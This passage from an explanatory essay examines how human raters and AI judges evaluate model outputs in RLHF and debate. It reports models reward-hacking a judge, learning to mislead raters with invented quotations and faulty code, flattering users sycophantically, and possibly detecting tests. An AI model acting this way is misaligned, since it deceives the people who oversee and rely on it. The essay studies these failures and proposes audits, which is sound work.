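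In one experiment, discussing the debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence was more useful, since judgments made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, but a developer could accept those and send the rest to an expert.

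AI judges gained little. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger AI judges already had most of the facts, so they had less to gain than people did. In other tests, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a false belief but revise it in response to good arguments. A judge that didn't change its answer may just have been following the first half of the instruction. These are older models, and newer ones may judge better.

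Ten topics are also a narrow basis for conclusions about debate in general. The researchers wrote the claims themselves, and no specialists checked them. A specialist might dispute one of the "true" statements, that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs.

The rules probably also made lying harder than it would be in practice. Debaters had to stay consistent with the general belief behind their claim. The side defending the false account of American policy therefore had to argue that working supersonic airliners didn't exist, against an opponent who could mention Concorde. An AI system trained to win would look for a lie that is easier to defend.

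### Tricks that work on judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested how much a debater can gain from presentation alone. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story, in which one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both AIs had the same facts and weren't allowed to invent any. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by framing the case early, padding it, using a logical fallacy or adding professional jargon. They rewrote the truthful side as often as the false one.

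These tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Only 30% of judges identified the manipulated side, and only 11% identified the trick. Judges who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

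Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, so those two mysteries may just have been easier. The two figures average about 52%, little better than guessing, which is at least as worrying as the tricks.

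The paper's title overstates its evidence. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary padding or jargon might have less effect. Nobody judged the stories with a single adviser, so the experiment can't show that debate is worse than the alternatives. An honest debater can also use jargon or speak at length. If both sides do this, the effects may partly cancel, though judges would then have to find the truth among even more jargon and padding.

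Debate seems to work best when judges can check something for themselves. The judges who did well in 2023 had certified quotations. In the detective study, among people who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%. Better judges may look for physical evidence, or some stories may have had more of it. Still, a developer could easily put the source next to every claim and ask raters to mark the evidence that decided their verdict.

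### What training does to a judge, and whether juries help

Training can produce tricks like those in the detective study even when researchers don't instruct the model to use them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained AI models against an AI judge, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A model that faced no opponent began to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced" to its answers. Having an opponent reduced this kind of cheating. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the first model reply to its opponent brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the better judge and no reply. But the weakened judge's verdicts still became less reliable as training went on.

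Carro and colleagues discuss a paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), who call this judge hacking. They argue that it could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

A jury helps only against tricks that fool a minority of people. If an argument fools each juror 40% of the time, independently, it will fool the majority of an eleven-person jury 25% of the time. At 60% per juror, it will fool the majority 75% of the time, so the jury does worse than one person. A debater in training will look for arguments that fool most people. A diverse jury could make these harder to find, because an argument that impresses engineers may not persuade nurses.

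Carro and colleagues tested juries of AI models. When all three jurors were copies of one model, outvoted jurors who were right switched to the wrong answer during discussion 25.8% of the time, while outvoted jurors who were wrong switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In juries of different models with different assigned backgrounds, outvoted jurors switched from right to wrong 18.7% of the time and from wrong to right 25.8% of the time, though with three jurors that reversal could be chance. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-member juries from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers didn't run the same comparison with people. Their debaters argued for assigned claims, so the juries never faced an opponent that had searched for their weaknesses.

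### Suggested labels

A suggested label gives the rater a verdict but not necessarily any reasons to check. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how raters respond to such labels. They hired 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy or unmet needs. Five people labeled each excerpt. Some raters worked alone, while others saw labels that an AI model had suggested.

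In the New York data, most raters chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels when they hadn't seen them, and 81% to 87% when they had, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Telling raters that the suggestions came from an AI did not make them less willing to accept them. With suggestions, raters were no faster, but they felt more confident. They also passed simple comprehension checks as often as before, so they hadn't stopped reading.

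GPT-4's suggestions changed what the raters found. Unassisted raters found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, and assisted raters found 19. The suggestions also raised GPT-4's own score. Schroeder and colleagues measured its labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missed labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 when compared with the unassisted raters' labels and 0.79 when compared with the assisted raters' labels.

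The assisted labels may have been better, since GPT-4 could have noticed themes the raters overlooked. The experiment had no independent answer key, so it can't rule this out. But a developer can't use those labels to measure GPT-4's accuracy, because GPT-4 helped write them.

### Testing an aid

To find out whether an aid makes raters more accurate, a developer needs questions with independently established answers, including some that the aid gets wrong, as in the study of students reading X-rays. The developer then randomly assigns raters to work with or without the aid. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the aid is right on 80% of them:

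| Raters | Right when the aid is right | Right when the aid is wrong | Right overall | Agree with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 70% | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| Use the aid and think for themselves | 90% | 66% | 85% | 79% |
| Copy the aid | 95% | 10% | 78% | 94% |

Raters who copy the aid are right 78% of the time overall, compared with 70% for raters with no aid. But the aid alone would have scored 80%, so the copying raters add cost and a few mistakes. Copying also becomes dangerous if the model in training learns to produce answers that fool the aid. If the aid's accuracy drops to 50%, raters who copy it will be right 53% of the time, well below those with no aid, while raters who think for themselves will still be right 78% of the time. The developer should repeat the test on outputs from the latest model.

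Questions of opinion have no answer key, but the developer can measure how much an AI's suggestion sways raters by randomizing it. Suppose 60% of raters call a joke hurtful when they see no suggestion. The developer then tells half of a new group that an AI considers the joke hurtful and the other half that an AI considers it harmless. If 80% of the first half and 35% of the second call it hurtful, the suggestion can move the result by 45 percentage points, and ratings given after seeing it are poor evidence of public opinion.

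The same approach works for the other aids. The developer can slip invented objections into a critic's list or switch which debater speaks first within the same story.

As a precaution, raters can record their own verdict before they see the aid. This takes longer, but it preserves an independent rating and shows how often the aid changes a right answer to a wrong one. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence or several alternative labels might also reduce copying.

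### Handing the ratings to an AI judge

If raters only copy an AI's verdicts, the developer could save money by using the verdicts directly, and many developers do. An AI judge can read the 30-page pipe report in seconds and probably knows more engineering than a lay rater. The developer can give it written principles to apply, as OpenAI did when it had a model rank answers by the Model Spec.

People still have to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict. Conflicts are fairly common, as the experiment with 21 chatbot principles showed. In the pipe report, keeping residents' bills low may conflict with preventing leaks in twenty years' time. Engineers can work out what each choice would cost, but their expertise can't settle how much today's residents should pay to benefit future ones.

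People also have to check that the judge understands the principles as they were meant, and agreement from a second AI isn't enough to show that it does. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better (F1 of 0.62) than either model's matched those of unassisted people (0.47 and 0.44). The two models may have shared an interpretation of the themes that most people didn't hold.

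The people who validate a judge shouldn't see its verdicts first, or its score will rise as GPT-4's did. Suppose specialists judge 400 randomly chosen outputs on their own and match the AI judge on 88% of them, give or take 3 percentage points. They should then look closely at outputs the judge approved, since weak judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. If 24 of 200 approved outputs are faulty, about 12% of the outputs the developer is rewarding are wrong.

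Specialists may not know what to look for, because a checklist of common human errors wouldn't include mistakes that only an AI would make. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns of such mistakes. Its example is an automated researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

To validate work like the pipe report, the developer might pay engineers to spend a week on each of 20 reports instead of paying lay raters to skim thousands. Even the engineers can't be sure how long the pipes will last, so the developer could also give the model a town's records from 2005 and compare its forecast with the leaks that followed, as long as those leaks weren't in its training data.

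## Testing the trained model for its raters' weaknesses

Agreement scores and golden questions test only the raters, but a developer can test the model itself by comparing its forecast with the leaks that followed. Even if the raters agreed with one another and followed the guide carefully, the model may have learned what they reward instead of what the developer asked them to judge. Its ratings will then rise without its answers improving.

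To find out whether this has happened, the developer can compare the change in approval with the change in correctness. It collects answers to the same questions from the model before and after training. Ordinary raters judge them under their usual conditions, and independent experts check them slowly, with access to the sources. Suppose that raters approve 90% of right answers throughout:

| Model | Correct | Approved by raters | Wrong answers approved |
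|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 66% | 30% |
| After training that improved its answers | 80% | 78% | 30% |
| After training that only made it more convincing | 60% | 78% | 60% |

Both trained models have the same approval rate, so a developer who looks only at ratings can't tell them apart. The false positive rate, shown in the last column, can also rise for an innocent reason, because a better model stops making obvious mistakes and the ones that remain are harder to spot. A fair comparison therefore uses only questions that both versions got wrong.

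### An experiment from 2024

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote a short program to solve a puzzle. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

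The researchers hired 45 people from Upwork for the reading task and kept 35 after a training phase, dropping those who were often wrong or agreed with the model blindly. They kept 10 of 20 students for the programming task. Both groups had good reason to be careful, because their pay depended on their accuracy. Readers had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Programmers had ten minutes, could run the code on their own tests, and earned between $1 and $9 depending on their accuracy and confidence.

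For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against two reward models in separate experiments. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. The researchers didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated raters' habits. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests, out of an average of 34. This reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

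| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options is worse than guessing. In programming, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, which suggests that nearly all the extra approvals went to programs that didn't work.

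Raters still made an effort after the model was trained. Readers used their full three minutes with both the untrained and trained models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540). The untrained model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, and raters noticed. The trained model's arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of those. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests.

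As a check, the researchers also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models did improve at the tasks, and they misled raters much less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, though a later review of the code questioned how realistic the rewards and training were.

### A replication that failed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment and found what they consider major bugs, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the code cut each passage so short that it usually lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as containing too little information. The reward models were given none of the passage during training, so they could reward an argument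 only for sounding right.

The critics then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passage, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passage again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. That is a fair reason to withhold the passage from the reward model, since a hurried rater may not read a long one either, but a weaker reason to withhold it from the model being trained, which had almost no way to earn reward except by sounding convincing.

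The critics corrected only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study. They also found cuts in about a third of the programming problems, along with a limit on program length that may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't retrain the programming model. The original figures are still good evidence that careful people can miss mistakes like these, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF produces them. The critics accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead.

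Other work has found that models can become less honest as their ratings improve. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of responses with a perfect rating rose by 48% after RLHF, to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, vague qualifying phrases increased by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the best-studied tendency that a model can pick up from ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants. In existing preference data, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one.

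Later measurements suggest the preference is weak and depends on who is rating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong, because agreeing with a true statement isn't a fault. Their AI grader matched the majority verdict of human labelers on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows how often the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one, minus how often it was less agreeable. Community Alignment is a dataset of ratings from people in five countries.

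| Kind of claim by the user | Anthropic's 2022 data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Wrong claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in these datasets is therefore reasonable. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn from it that agreement in general earns reward.

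Raters might favor a user's mistake because agreeing seems kinder, or because they believe the same thing. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that shared mistakes are a worse problem when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers. Someone who thinks cold water kills yeast may ask a question that assumes it and then reward the chatbot for agreeing. Of the three datasets' raters, Chatbot Arena's voters, who write their own requests, rewarded agreement with wrong moral claims most, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle whether the conjecture is right.

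Shapira and colleagues also show how a slight preference can grow during training. In a simple case, where all the agreeing answers to a request have one reward and all the correcting answers have another, their result reduces to:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × reward gap)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer. The reward gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. If β is 5, the model will agree 41% of the time after training, and if β is 10, 65% of the time. If only 45% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, training with a β of 5 lowers the rate to 8%, which is what the developer wants.

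A few strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences. If 55% of raters favor the agreeing answer in nine of ten pairs, but only 5% do in the tenth, the average gap is −0.11 and training will reduce sycophancy. So a developer can't predict the result just by counting the pairs the agreeing answer won.

To see how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took questions where the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Using the reward model to pick from more candidate replies made the chosen reply more likely to be sycophantic on those questions and less likely on the others.

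Raters aren't the only possible source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only been pre-trained, but present in every post-trained one. Post-training also includes imitating demonstrations, so this doesn't show that ratings were the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 finished models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often when a profile of the user came just before the question, even though no new ratings were involved.

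Most of these studies also rely on researchers or AI graders to decide what counts as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes such research for not examining how people perceive the answers. A developer could ask users whether a reply flattered them, although users may not notice successful flattery.

### Confidence and length

The bread example depends on raters favoring a confident explanation over a correct one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by generating answers that varied in assertiveness. People preferred the more assertive answers, and the tone also distorted their judgments of how many errors an answer contained. Asking raters to score accuracy separately from overall quality therefore doesn't fully solve the problem.

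Reward models can exaggerate raters' tastes or reverse them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while trying to keep everything else the same. People slightly disliked these features on average (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), but a strong reward model tended to score answers with them higher (+0.36). In a sample of the data used to train such reward models, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time.

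One explanation is that jargon often appears in answers that are better for other reasons, and the reward model learns to reward the jargon itself. Replacing human raters with AI judges may not help. In the same experiments, AI judges picked the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Human raters' preference for length also seems mild. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that longer answers were only slightly more likely to win. Developers often correct for length by subtracting points for each extra word.

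But the correction can cause other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small model with and without a length penalty, four times at each setting. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed these problems. Without the penalty, the model's confidence and accuracy didn't change.

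When a model can no longer earn reward by writing more, training probably pushes it toward another feature that the reward model scores highly. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had gone rather than shifted to another feature. They recommend measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together, on answers from a model trained with the corrected reward.

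### The update OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this change, combined with others involving memory and newer data, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

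Before the release, several expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company later said this decision was wrong and promised to let testers' doubts block a release even when users' ratings are good.

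The user trial was a weak check because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. The testers judged by a different standard, the company's Model Spec, and could notice a fault that pleased users.

The new reward came from unpaid users judging answers to their own questions, so this case doesn't show that paid raters cause sycophancy. OpenAI also made several changes at once without publishing a test that isolates any of them, and it called its explanation an early assessment. If the main reward signal included paid raters' judgments, they may have helped to restrain sycophancy, but OpenAI hasn't said what went into that signal.

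### A short audit

A developer can look for these problems in four steps.

1. **Bring in a fresh expert panel.** The developer picks 400 requests and collects answers from the model before and after training. Some requests should contain a mistaken claim by the user and others a correct one, so that a model can't pass by contradicting everybody. Experts who had no part in the original ratings or the guide check the answers without a time limit or any sign of which version wrote them. Ordinary raters judge the same answers under their usual conditions, and nobody sees the same question twice. With 400 answers per version, chance will rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 percentage points. If approval rises by 12 points and correctness doesn't rise, the model has probably learned to please its raters. The developer should also compare length, confidence and agreement with the user.

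2. **Have different groups rate the answers.** These could be the original raters, new raters hired in the same way, and a representative sample of the public. If only the original raters prefer the new model, it has probably learned their particular tastes. If every group prefers it but the experts find no improvement, the weakness is more widely shared. On questions of opinion, the public sample is the better comparison.

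3. **Retrain the reward model without suspect raters.** Removing inconsistent raters doesn't reliably improve a reward model, so the developer needs a comparison. It trains one version without the suspect raters' data and another without the same amount of data from randomly chosen raters. Each version then picks the best of 16 answers to every test request, which is much cheaper than retraining the language model. If both pick equally sycophantic answers, the suspects probably weren't the main cause. The developer should also try leaving out whole shifts or vendors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful conditions could push many raters' judgments in the same direction. They present this as a hypothesis and haven't yet tested it.

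4. **Publish who rated and under what terms.** The record should give the number of raters, how the developer recruited them, where they live, what they earned (including for waiting), how long they had per item, and how many the developer removed and why. It should also include the results of the first three steps. Inside the company, every rating needs an anonymous rater ID and a note of the shift and the version of the guide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that the preference data available to researchers often lacks reliable rater IDs and usually contains nothing about breaks or workload. Without the IDs, nobody can repeat the third step.
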